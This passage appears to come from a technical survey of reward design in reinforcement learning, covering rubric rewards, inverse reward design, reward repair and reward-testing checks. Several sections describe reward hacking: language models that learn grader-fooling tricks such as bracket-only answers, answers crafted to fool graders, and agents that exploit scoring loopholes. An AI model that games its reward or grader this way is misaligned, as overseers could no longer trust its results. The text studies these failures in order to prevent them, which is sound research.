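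|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and it helps mainly in long runs. Training on the full rubric and stopping at the peak would have produced a better model than any of the late averages, but finding the peak requires the expensive grader.

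Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In their four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

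Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria ask for a clear structure in different words and each has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and dropping whole groups, which further improved the late scores at every model size. Dropping too much does harm. At a drop rate of 60 per cent, the late medical score was half a point below that of the full rubric.

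### Checkable criteria and essential criteria

Another remedy is to give the grader fewer decisions. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position, a language model only copies the value out of the answer, and an ordinary program checks it. The copying model does not see the correct value, so it cannot copy that down by mistake. A language model still judges the remaining criteria, but it does not see the image, because it might otherwise work out the solution itself and credit an answer that never gave it.

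To test the grader, the researchers wrote 1,000 bad answers of four kinds. The table shows how often it wrongly gave credit for two of them:

| Grader | No final answer | Written to fool the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the checking program | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With the correct values visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |

All three versions were about 95 per cent accurate on normal answers, so testing on those alone would not have revealed the difference between them. Even the full system gave undeserved credit to nearly a fifth of the answers written to fool it.

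Yu and colleagues also change how the scores combine. In a weighted sum, several minor successes can make up for a serious failure, so in the blood-test example, an answer that leaves out fasting altogether still scores 0.6. Their system marks some criteria as essential and gives the whole answer zero if it fails any of them or only partly meets two or more. The other criteria count only if the answer passes this check. This resembles the thresholds and priorities for competing needs. It also makes grading errors more serious, because one wrong decision on an essential criterion affects the entire score.

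Before combining the scores, the system spreads out those that are close together. If three answers score 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 on a criterion, their scores become 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which strengthens the training signal in favor of the best one. Spreading the scores also makes results on the essential criteria depend partly on the other answers in the group, so an answer can count as only partly meeting a criterion because the others did slightly better.

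The researchers trained a Qwen3 vision-language model on three datasets and compared their reward with one that checks only the final answer. The model's average score over 15 benchmarks was 73.5 before training, between 76.4 and 77.4 with the answer-only reward, and between 77.7 and 78.2 with theirs. For both rewards, they reported the checkpoint that did best on the same benchmarks. The comparison supports adding rubrics to final-answer checks, but it does not separate the effects of the checking program, the essential criteria and the stretched scores.

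Changing how a rubric's criteria are combined does not always help. Yang and colleagues tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. Its late medical score was 27.0, below the 28.2 of the unmodified rubric. They suggest the answers differ most on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

None of these methods adds a criterion that is missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria against specific faults, or updating the rubric as new faults appear, but they tested neither. RIFL, an earlier system, adds a fixed list of penalties for known failures, but someone has to write that list. Penalizing false statements also demands more of the grader. Reading the answer is enough to confirm that it mentions fasting, but confirming that everything else in it is true requires medical knowledge.

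## Correcting a rough hand-written reward with human feedback

Designers often know that parts of a reward they wrote by hand, or had a language model write, are wrong. They can keep that reward and use feedback to work out what it should have been. Learning a new reward from comparisons would discard the parts that are already right.

### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true objective rather than as its definition. Designers write a reward for certain environments and check that it works there, so it is good evidence only for what those environments contained.

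Suppose a robot can reach its goal by four squares of dirt track or by two squares of grass. The designer writes −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, and the robot takes the track, as the designer wanted. Nobody thought about lava, so the code gives it 0. Inverse reward design asks how likely the designer would have been to write this reward under each possible true reward:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in the design environment)

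The number β measures how reliable the designer is. The designer writes rewards at random when β = 0 and almost always writes one that works when β is high. The method turns these values into probabilities by dividing each one by their sum over all the rewards the designer might have written.

Suppose there were only two such rewards, one leading to the track and one to the grass, and β = 1. If grass is truly worth −3, the track returns −4 and the grass −6, so the probability that the designer chooses the reward leading to the track is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If grass is worth −1, the track still returns −4 but the grass returns −2, so the probability is 0.12. If the two values were equally likely beforehand, −3 has an 88 per cent chance of being right once the designer has chosen the reward leading to the track.

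The same calculation reveals nothing about lava. Whether lava is truly worth −10, 0 or +10, the robot behaves equally well in an environment without any, so all three values remain as likely as they were before. Now the robot meets a new map, where it can cross two squares of dirt and one of lava, or go around on six squares of dirt:

| True reward for lava | Through the lava | Around it |
|---|---|---|
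| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −12 | −6 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally drives through. A robot that maximises the average over possible rewards also drives through, because this is the same as planning with a single average reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which here goes around.

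A less extreme form of caution is to lower an option's value according to how uncertain that value is. In an example from *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tile has an unknown reward with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. Crossing the tile has an average value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around. Subtracting two standard deviations of the value of crossing lowers it to 2.7, so the agent goes around.

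The route chosen by worst-case planning depends on the baseline used to measure reward. If the designer measures everything relative to the lava route, that route scores 0 in all three cases, while going around scores 6, −4 and −14. The worst case for going around is −14, which is lower than 0, so a robot planning for the worst case drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring reward relative to the robot's average behaviour in the design environment.

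In tests on grid maps, the cautious robot avoided lava that the designer had forgotten, even when it had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. It did less well when the written reward relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The robot would also avoid good surprises, going around an unknown square even if it held a pot of gold. The method can find the true reward only if it is among the candidates, which in these tests were all weighted sums of features.

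*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a similarly cautious approach by training the policy against the whole set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

### Comparing rewards, or writing one per environment

A single hand-written reward identifies only the behaviour the designer likes best. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of Alice, who wants an agent to book cheap flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop one, and never notices that she has left overnight flying out of the reward.

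The system asks the designer to choose between two candidate rewards, one that would make the agent take a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it take an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she prefers the daytime flight because the overnight one costs her the equivalent of $9. The system can then infer that she dislikes flying overnight. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five answers to small questions like this led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did.

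Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The method treats each reward as separate evidence about a common true reward, which it infers by multiplying their likelihoods. In two user studies, one on grid maps and one with a robot arm, this took 51 per cent less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. Participants rated it 85 per cent easier, and the shortfall in true return on new environments was 70 per cent smaller.

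In the grid study, the researchers showed participants the desired path, so participants had to reproduce a known behaviour rather than decide what they valued. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and the two methods performed about equally well when every environment contained all of them.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the computer chooses the next environment by looking for one where the remaining candidate rewards disagree, and the designer revises the reward there. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly.

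### HERON: ranking the signals

Some designers know which reward signals matter most but cannot give them sensible weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces HERON for this case. The designer ranks the signals, and a program compares pairs of runs, starting with the most important signal. If the runs differ on that signal by more than a margin, normally one standard deviation, the program prefers the better run. Otherwise it moves to the next signal, and it discards the pair if no signal separates them. A reward model then learns from these comparisons with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so nobody has to label any runs.

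Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on traffic lights, where the benchmark's true reward is a weighted sum of six signals, including queue length and waiting time. HERON's agents scored higher on that sum than agents trained on it directly. Searching for good weights without a ranking could also produce strong agents, but took 5 to 15 times as many tuning runs. The gain was small in code generation, where HERON's model solved 10.2 per cent of the problems with 50 attempts at each, compared with 9.8 per cent for the best model trained on a hand-written reward.

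HERON was also tested on four simulated robots whose signals had no obvious ranking. It did at least slightly better than hand-chosen weights on all four, but on one it scored 0.62, against 0.94 for the true reward.

A ranking contains no exchange rate, so a difference just over the margin on the first signal outweighs any difference on the second. The margins can also make the comparisons inconsistent. Suppose the margin is 3 cars for queues and 15 seconds for waits:

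| Run | Average queue | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 cars | 80 seconds |
| B | 12 cars | 60 seconds |
| C | 14 cars | 40 seconds |

A and B have queues too similar in length to separate them, so the comparison falls to waiting time, and B wins. C beats B in the same way. But A beats C on queue length. These three results form a cycle, so no reward can fit them all, just as no reward could fit the majority preferences of the three passengers.

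### Learning only the error

A more direct approach is to keep the written reward and learn a correction to add to it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, do this with ordinary preference learning. They rescale the starting reward to have a standard deviation of 1, and a neural network adds a correction between −1 and 1 at each step. They train the network so that the sum fits the preference labels. The starting reward can come from a person, a language model or demonstrations.

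They tested this on eight simulated robot tasks, mostly with labels computed from the true reward. When they cut the number of labels sharply, success with PEBBLE, which learns from scratch, fell below 60 per cent. With a starting reward written by a person or a language model, success stayed at 85 per cent or more. The starting reward also helped when some labels were wrong. In a button-pressing task with 10 per cent of the labels wrong, a method that learned from scratch succeeded 16 per cent of the time, but 99 per cent when it started from a hand-written reward. With 15 per cent wrong, the figures were 2 and 46 per cent.

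Five volunteers also gave 400 labels for a window-opening task, and again the correction worked better than learning from scratch. However, the screen showed them each clip's total reward, so their answers were not purely their own judgements.

These starting rewards were crude but mostly encouraged useful behaviour, such as moving the robot's hand towards the object. Correcting rewards that lead to reward hacking is a harder test of human feedback.

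### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) for written rewards that produce bad behaviour from the start. This is a case that inverse reward design excludes, because it assumes that the written reward worked in the environments the designer considered. PBRR also learns a correction, g:

repaired reward(s, a, s′) = written reward(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

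It needs a reference policy as well, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. The correction starts at zero, and each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Collect runs from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. Ask the labeller to compare each run of one policy with each run of the other.
4. Fit g again from scratch, using all the comparisons so far.

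If the new policy has found an exploit, its runs will look bad next to the reference runs, and the labels will show where the reward is too high. Comparing two runs that both use the exploit would reveal much less.

PBRR also changes how g learns. Write g(A) for the discounted sum of the corrections over run A. The loss has three parts:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × L⁺ + λ₂ × L⁻

- The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the repaired reward. It makes the repaired reward agree with the labeller.
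- L⁺ covers the pairs that the original written reward already ranks correctly. It is the average of g(A)² + g(B)² over those pairs, and it discourages changes where the written reward seems to be right.
- L⁻ covers the pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly. It is the average of g² for the preferred run only. The loss can therefore fix the ranking more cheaply by lowering the reward of the worse run than by raising that of the better one.

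A choice between four options shows why the direction of the correction matters:

| Option | Written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B, chosen by the reference policy | 3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

The agent first chooses A. The labeller compares A with B and prefers B. If training lowers A's reward to just under 3, the agent next chooses C, the best option, after a single comparison. If training instead raises B's reward above 10, the agent chooses B, as the reference policy does, so it learns nothing from further comparisons.

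The method relies on the written reward overrating bad options, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe is true of most known cases of reward hacking. Suppose instead that D is truly worth 9. After the first correction the agent chooses C, and the labeller prefers C to B. The written reward already ranks them that way, so the agent has no reason to try D. To make the method less dependent on this assumption, the researchers set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so the two penalties shrink as that number grows.

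*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps a learned reward model fixed and corrects it by lowering the reward locally where someone has found a fault.

### Results on four tasks

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on the pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks and on a harder layout of the tomato gridworld. For insulin, the written reward was the cost of treatment and the true reward was the patient's health. They ran each method with three random seeds and compared PBRR with three main alternatives:

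- learning a reward from scratch, with the reference policy's runs added to help exploration;
- residual reward modelling, as in Cao and colleagues' work;
- optimising the written reward while staying near the reference policy, using the penalties from *Correlated Proxies*.

The researchers tuned the last of these using the true reward, which a real designer would not have. It still did worse than PBRR because the reference policies were too weak to be worth staying close to. PBRR ended up better than the reference policy on every task.

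| Task | Labels per round | PBRR against the alternatives | More damaging penalty to remove | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 6,241 | Better | L⁺ | Improved the policy |
| Insulin | 1,521 | Better | L⁻ | Eventually made it worse |
| Traffic | 361 | Tied with learning from scratch | Neither | No harm |
| Tomatoes | 361 | Better | Neither | – |

The third column shows performance after two rounds of labels. Some of the alternatives caught up later, but their results often fluctuated between rounds, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward would not know when to stop. The researchers later ran each method with six more seeds. PBRR was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round on each task except traffic, and no alternative was significantly better than PBRR once it had received labels.

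Removing L⁺ or L⁻ alone hurt PBRR only on the pandemic and insulin tasks, but removing both made it worse and less stable on all four tasks. The comparisons with the reference policy also mattered. Even with the three-part loss, residual reward modelling was less efficient than PBRR on every task except traffic.

The tomato task shows how the alternatives fail. The written reward led the agent to the square that makes all the tomatoes look watered. In residual reward modelling, all the runs being compared headed for that square, and the better ones passed more tomatoes on the way. The method learned to reward those few tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. After 1,800 labels, a reward model trained from scratch gave reward for being on any tomato square, so the agent stood on one tomato, although only the first visit to each has any true value. PBRR without L⁺ and L⁻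 raised the reward for the three tomatoes that the reference policy watered, and the agent ignored the others.

To test longer training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards. The policies did nearly as well as possible at first, but in the insulin task they got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, presumably because they had reached behaviour that no comparison covered. The researchers suggest training a new policy for only as many steps as the repair used. That is sensible, but it means the repaired reward is not safe to optimise without limit.

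### Simulated labels, reference policies and proofs

The Bradley–Terry model generated all of these labels from the true reward. Real labellers would find the task much harder. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per answer for short clips. At that speed, one round of the pandemic task would take 5 to 9 hours, and each run covers 192 days of policy. The 6,241 pairs come from only 158 runs, so a person could save time by ranking the runs instead, if they could judge them consistently.

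The simulated labeller also judges insulin treatment mostly by the start of each segment. To save memory, the researchers cut each run into segments of nearly a week. With a discount factor of 0.99 for each five-minute step, about 95 per cent of the weight falls on the first 25 hours of a segment, although a doctor would probably care about the whole week.

In the tomato task, slightly noisier labels did not affect performance, but doubling the noise reduced it. With doubled noise, a labeller who would have judged a given pair correctly 90 per cent of the time does so only 75 per cent of the time.

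The method needs a reference policy, but replacing it with a randomly initialised one hardly changed performance in experiments, since the policy only has to provide a useful contrast. A random policy is an option only where bad runs are harmless, which rules out collecting random insulin treatments from real patients.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of result about PBRR. The first is an upper bound on how much return a variant of the method loses while it learns. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for an earlier method. It requires that the return be a weighted sum of known features and that the variant sometimes compare the two policies it is most uncertain about. The version used in the experiments never makes that comparison, so the bound does not apply to it.

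The second result is that if the policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This is because the labeller has already compared this policy's runs with the reference runs, and the repaired reward matches every comparison. The policy is the best one under the repaired reward, so that reward cannot rank its runs below the reference runs, and therefore neither can the labeller.

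This guarantee applies to the right algorithm but assumes a labeller who never makes mistakes, compares every possible run of the two policies, and judges by regret. The simulated labels were noisy, covered only a sample of runs, and were based on summed reward. The guarantee is also only as strong as the reference policy, so it is very weak when that policy is random.

### When to repair and when to start again

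Repair should need fewer labels when the written reward is mostly right and its errors are mostly in behaviour the agent will quickly reveal. The blocked on-ramp is an error of this kind, although the tie on traffic shows that repair won't necessarily need fewer labels. Learning from scratch needs labels for everything the designer already knew, so it makes more sense when the designer knows very little. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues started PBRR from a random neural network instead of a written reward, it did not come close to the best policy in the tomato task.

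Cao and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their robots still learned from random starting rewards, and even from one with its sign reversed. Differences between the methods may explain this. Their network receives the starting reward as an input, so it can learn that low values indicate good behaviour, and their loss does not protect pairs that the starting reward ranks correctly. PBRR's loss does protect them, so PBRR benefits more from a good starting reward and corrects a bad one more slowly.

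A starting reward that undervalues some good behaviour is a risk even when the rest of the reward is sensible. In one test, the hand-written reward penalised the tomato agent for visiting three of the nine tomatoes. PBRR still came close to the best policy, but it needed more labels. In a larger environment, the agent might never try the undervalued behaviour, so the labeller would never get to approve of it.

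## Testing a reward function

Someone has to notice that a reward function is wrong before they can fix it. The easiest way to check is to calculate the reward it would give for a few imagined runs before training an agent on it.

### Eight checks

For their study of driving rewards, Knox and colleagues drew up eight sanity checks. A reward is faulty if any of these four statements is true of it:

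1. It pays for behaviour that usually helps, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, and does so without a safe method such as potential-based shaping.
2. It ranks two runs in the opposite order to the one nearly everyone would choose.
3. It accepts more risk than people would.
4. Trained agents show a bad habit that the reward encourages.

The other four are warning signs:

5. The reward leaves out an outcome that matters.
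6. It counts one outcome twice, for example by penalising both collisions and repair bills.
7. The designers tuned it by watching agents train.
8. They did not write down the full problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run.

Only the check for bad habits needs a trained agent. Knox and colleagues applied the list to 19 publications on self-driving cars and found reward shaping in at least 13 of them. One reward penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their reward had used trial and error.

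### Does the reward prefer a crash to staying parked?

To check how a reward function ranks runs, the designer needs two runs that everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the published reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed the higher return.

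A reward function can easily score a crash higher than staying still. If a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 for a collision, crashing halfway through a 10 km trip earns 2 points, while staying parked earns 0. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar problem with penalties for delay. A car stuck behind an obstacle that never moves may lose less by driving into it than by waiting.

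### How much risk does the reward accept?

A reward that ranks a certain crash below parking can still be reckless about possible crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues find the probability p of completing the trip at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Suppose the returns are 0 for staying parked, 10 for a successful trip and −90 for a crash. If a trip succeeds with probability p, driving and staying parked have equal expected returns when 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 9 × 10 + 5 = 95 km per crash at that rate. A car that crashes once every 100 km therefore has a higher expected return than one that stays parked.

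Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with accident figures for American drivers. None of the rewards required a car to be safer than a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for such a driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, so real safety standards don't apply to it.)

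A designer can also work backwards from an acceptable risk. To require 500,000 km between collisions on the same 10 km trips, the designer must make one crash bad enough to cancel out the returns from about 50,000 successful trips. The return for a crash should therefore be about −500,000 instead of −90.

One objection is that an agent facing such a penalty will learn never to move. Staying still is the right choice for an agent that still drives badly, but it prevents the agent from improving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value during training.

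### The trajectory alignment coefficient

These two checks use only three kinds of run. To compare a reward with a person's judgement of many runs, Muslimani and colleagues propose the trajectory alignment coefficient (TAC). A person says which run in each pair is better, and a program checks which one the reward gives the higher return. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

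TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only according to the person. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement.

In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. They add a risky car that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise, with an average return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. A sensible person would rather leave the car parked than take that risk:

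| Pair | Person prefers | Reward prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Success or parked | Success | Success |
| Success or risky | Success | Success |
| Success or crash | Success | Success |
| Parked or risky | Parked | Risky |
| Parked or crash | Parked | Parked |
| Risky or crash | Risky | Risky |

Five pairs agree, one disagrees and there are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If the reward had given the parked car and the risky car equal returns, the score would have been 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91.

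The score weights every pair equally. A reward that misordered only this pair would score 0.67, and so would one that misordered only two almost equally good drives. The designer should therefore check which pairs the reward misorders, as well as looking at the score.

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number does not change the score. Potential-based shaping does not change it either, if the runs are unlimited and all begin from the same distribution of starting states. The choice of runs affects the score, but a small set can be enough if it is varied. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 varied runs were highly correlated with scores based on 1,200.

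The researchers also asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty, given a ranking of 12 runs. The practitioners picked the reward that trained the better agent 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent of the time with it. However, the researchers produced the ranking from the true objective, so it was more reliable than a real expert's might be.

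### Designing a reward with the score

Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two rewards. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a second study, in which 11 other practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs with the researcher's choices. Whenever participants changed the weights, they saw the new return for each clip, and six of them also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

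The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often the craft touched down on the landing pad:

| | With the coefficient | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average landing success | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |

Participants with the coefficient also reported a 30 per cent lower workload. The difference in landing success was only just statistically significant, and a single participant could have changed it a lot. The average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20, which is possible with five scores between 0 and 1 only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. The work also remained laborious, since even the participants with the coefficient adjusted their weights more than 40 times.

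### Training a reward model on the score

A computer could make these adjustments, but the coefficient is hard to optimise directly because it changes only when a pair switches order. The researchers therefore designed a smooth version, Soft-TAC. For each comparison between runs A and B, it computes

y × tanh(α × (G(A) − G(B)))

where y is 1 if the labeller preferred A and −1 if the labeller preferred B. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α sets how steeply. The loss is 1 minus the average over all comparisons. If there are no ties, this average approaches the coefficient as α increases.

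When a label strongly contradicts the reward model's scores, it has much less effect on training with Soft-TAC than with the usual cross-entropy loss. Suppose the model scores A 5 points above B, but the labeller chose B. Narrowing the gap by a small amount lowers the cross-entropy loss by 0.99 times that amount, but with α = 1 it lowers the Soft-TAC loss by only 0.0002 times that amount. The label therefore has almost no effect under Soft-TAC, which helps if the labeller slipped. But if the label is right, the model's mistake may never be corrected.

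The researchers prove that, as α grows without limit, the rewards that minimise the loss are exactly those that agree with every label, provided the labels contain no mistakes and the model can represent such a reward. They also prove that random mistakes don't change the best solution, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. In practice α has to be finite, because in the infinite limit tanh becomes a step with no slope to train on.

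They compared the two losses on Lunar Lander, two simulated robots (Reacher and Hopper) and the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*. The last column shows agents trained on the reward that came with each task:

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Existing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landing success | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Reacher, return | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper, return | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
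| *Gran Turismo 7*, lap time in seconds | 270.7 | 277.7 | 276.0 |

Only the difference in lap times was statistically significant. In the first three tasks, both learned rewards fell well short of the existing one.

For the lap times, the researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of drives by which was faster, and the model learned only the weight on progress along the track. The learned weight was 7.0 with Soft-TAC and 0.5 with cross-entropy, because under cross-entropy a few pairs that the model could not fit cancelled out the rest. For races against other cars, the researchers also used Soft-TAC to learn an aggressive style and a timid one from 118 comparisons. The aggressive drivers trained with Soft-TAC left the track more often than those trained with cross-entropy, but they did not overtake significantly more or finish higher.

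### A high score can hide a serious mistake

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the coefficient to judge EARS, partly because it reflects how a reward ranks all the sampled trajectories, not only the best ones. But an agent looks for the trajectory with the highest return, so one mistake at the top of the ranking can matter more than thousands of correct comparisons elsewhere.

Suppose a designer tests a reward on 500 trajectories, which form 124,750 pairs. The reward orders 499 of the trajectories correctly but ranks the worst one first. It misorders only the 499 pairs that include that trajectory, so its Kendall correlation with the correct ranking is 1 − 2 × 499 / 124,750 = 0.992. The designer would probably accept the reward, and a capable agent would learn the worst behaviour in the sample.

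The sample of runs used to test a reward may well not include the behaviour that exploits it. If an exploit occurs in one run in a million before training, 500 runs have only a 0.05 per cent chance of containing it. If they don't contain it, the agreement score would be a perfect 1. A sample can show that a reward is wrong, but good agreement is only weak evidence that the reward is right for the runs that training will find.

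Good ranking also doesn't guarantee fast learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training with an accurate reward model can improve the true reward much more slowly than training with an inaccurate one. This happens when the accurate model gives nearly equal rewards to everything the starting policy produces, which provides little signal for training. The coefficient doesn't reflect this problem because it ignores the sizes of the differences between rewards.

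*STARC* (2023) defines distances between two reward functions, and these distances bound the worst-case loss from optimising one function instead of the other. They require a trusted reward for comparison, so they can help a designer who has simplified a known reward, but not one who has never had the right reward.

### Testing the reward on the agent's own failures

Designers can get a better warning by testing the reward on what the agent already does. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot that had to open the middle of several drawers. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots. When given a randomly chosen successful attempt and a randomly chosen failed one, Robometer scored the successful one higher about 85 per cent of the time.

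That figure hid a problem. About 17 per cent of the failures were attempts in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, and Robometer barely distinguished these from successes:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

Robometer's accuracy was 0.54 when the failure involved the wrong drawer and 0.91 for all other failures, in which the robot usually achieved very little. Training on Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The pattern was similar on a physical robot.

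Luo and colleagues propose a check that needs only the untrained policy. The designer runs it a few hundred times, labels each kind of outcome and scores every run with the reward. A failure should become more common if its average reward is higher than that of the runs it could replace. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer can replace any other outcome. In a second task, the robot had to stack a target cube and could stack a decoy instead, so stacking the decoy replaces stacking the target:

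| Task and reward | Average reward for using the wrong object | Average reward for what it replaces | Wrong-object failures before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, corrected | 0.19 | 0.27 | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, corrected | 0.01 | 0.55 | 20% → 0% |

To correct the reward, a program moved every object that the instruction did not mention back to its original place and rendered the images again, and Robometer scored the new images. The robot then got no credit for moving the wrong object. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of the researchers' studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. The check covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that someone has thought to label, but training can create new ones.

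*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) combines how often a language model produces a trick with how often the grader accepts it. If the model gives 256 answers at each training step, a trick that appears in 2 per cent of them and is accepted 60 per cent of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step. A trick that appears in 0.5 per cent and is accepted 90 per cent of the time earns about 1.2, so the model will probably learn to exploit the more common trick first.

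The tricks included answering with a single bracket or with only the words "Thought process:". This calculation predicted the first trick in all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit a grader. The grader's error rate alone predicted it in six of those runs, and how often the model produced each trick predicted it in two. The researchers had taught the small model these tricks because it almost never used them otherwise. The calculation did not predict which tricks would take over later in training, so a designer would need to repeat the audit.

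### Is the reward wrong, or did learning fail?

A trained agent may behave badly because its reward is wrong or because it failed to learn the best policy for that reward. Calculating the best policy can show which. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, demonstrates this with an agent on a grid with pits. If falling into a pit earns +20, the reward is wrong, because the best policy is to head for the nearest pit. Agents learned to do so in all ten training runs. If a pit earns less than about 7.8, the best policy avoids pits, so an agent that still ends up in one has failed to learn. The two cases look the same to an observer, and the second was at first mistaken for reward hacking.

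In larger tasks, nobody can calculate the best policy. Knox and colleagues suggest editing a bad run just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two runs. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point each time it leaves the depot with a parcel. It leaves 40 times in a day but delivers only 10 parcels, because it keeps turning back. In the edited run it completes every trip, so it has time to leave only 15 times. The bad run earns 40 points and the edited run earns 15, so the reward function has a loophole.

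### Searching for loopholes

Once a designer has found a loophole, a program can keep testing for it. *StoreBench* (2026), a simulated business for testing AI agents, searched 756 trials and the simulator's code for exploits. It closed each one and added it to an automated agent that tries every known exploit whenever the scoring is recalibrated. That agent now scores 0.04 on average, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for simple strategies that trade honestly. This stops old loopholes from returning unnoticed, but the agent tests only for exploits already found.

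### Retraining on a frozen reward

A learned reward may work only for the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested this by freezing the reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and varied how much the original agent trained between rounds of labelling. With more training between rounds, the original agent performed better but the new agents performed worse. They suspect that the extra training meant most of the labelled clips showed good running, so the reward model learned little about how an untrained agent moves.

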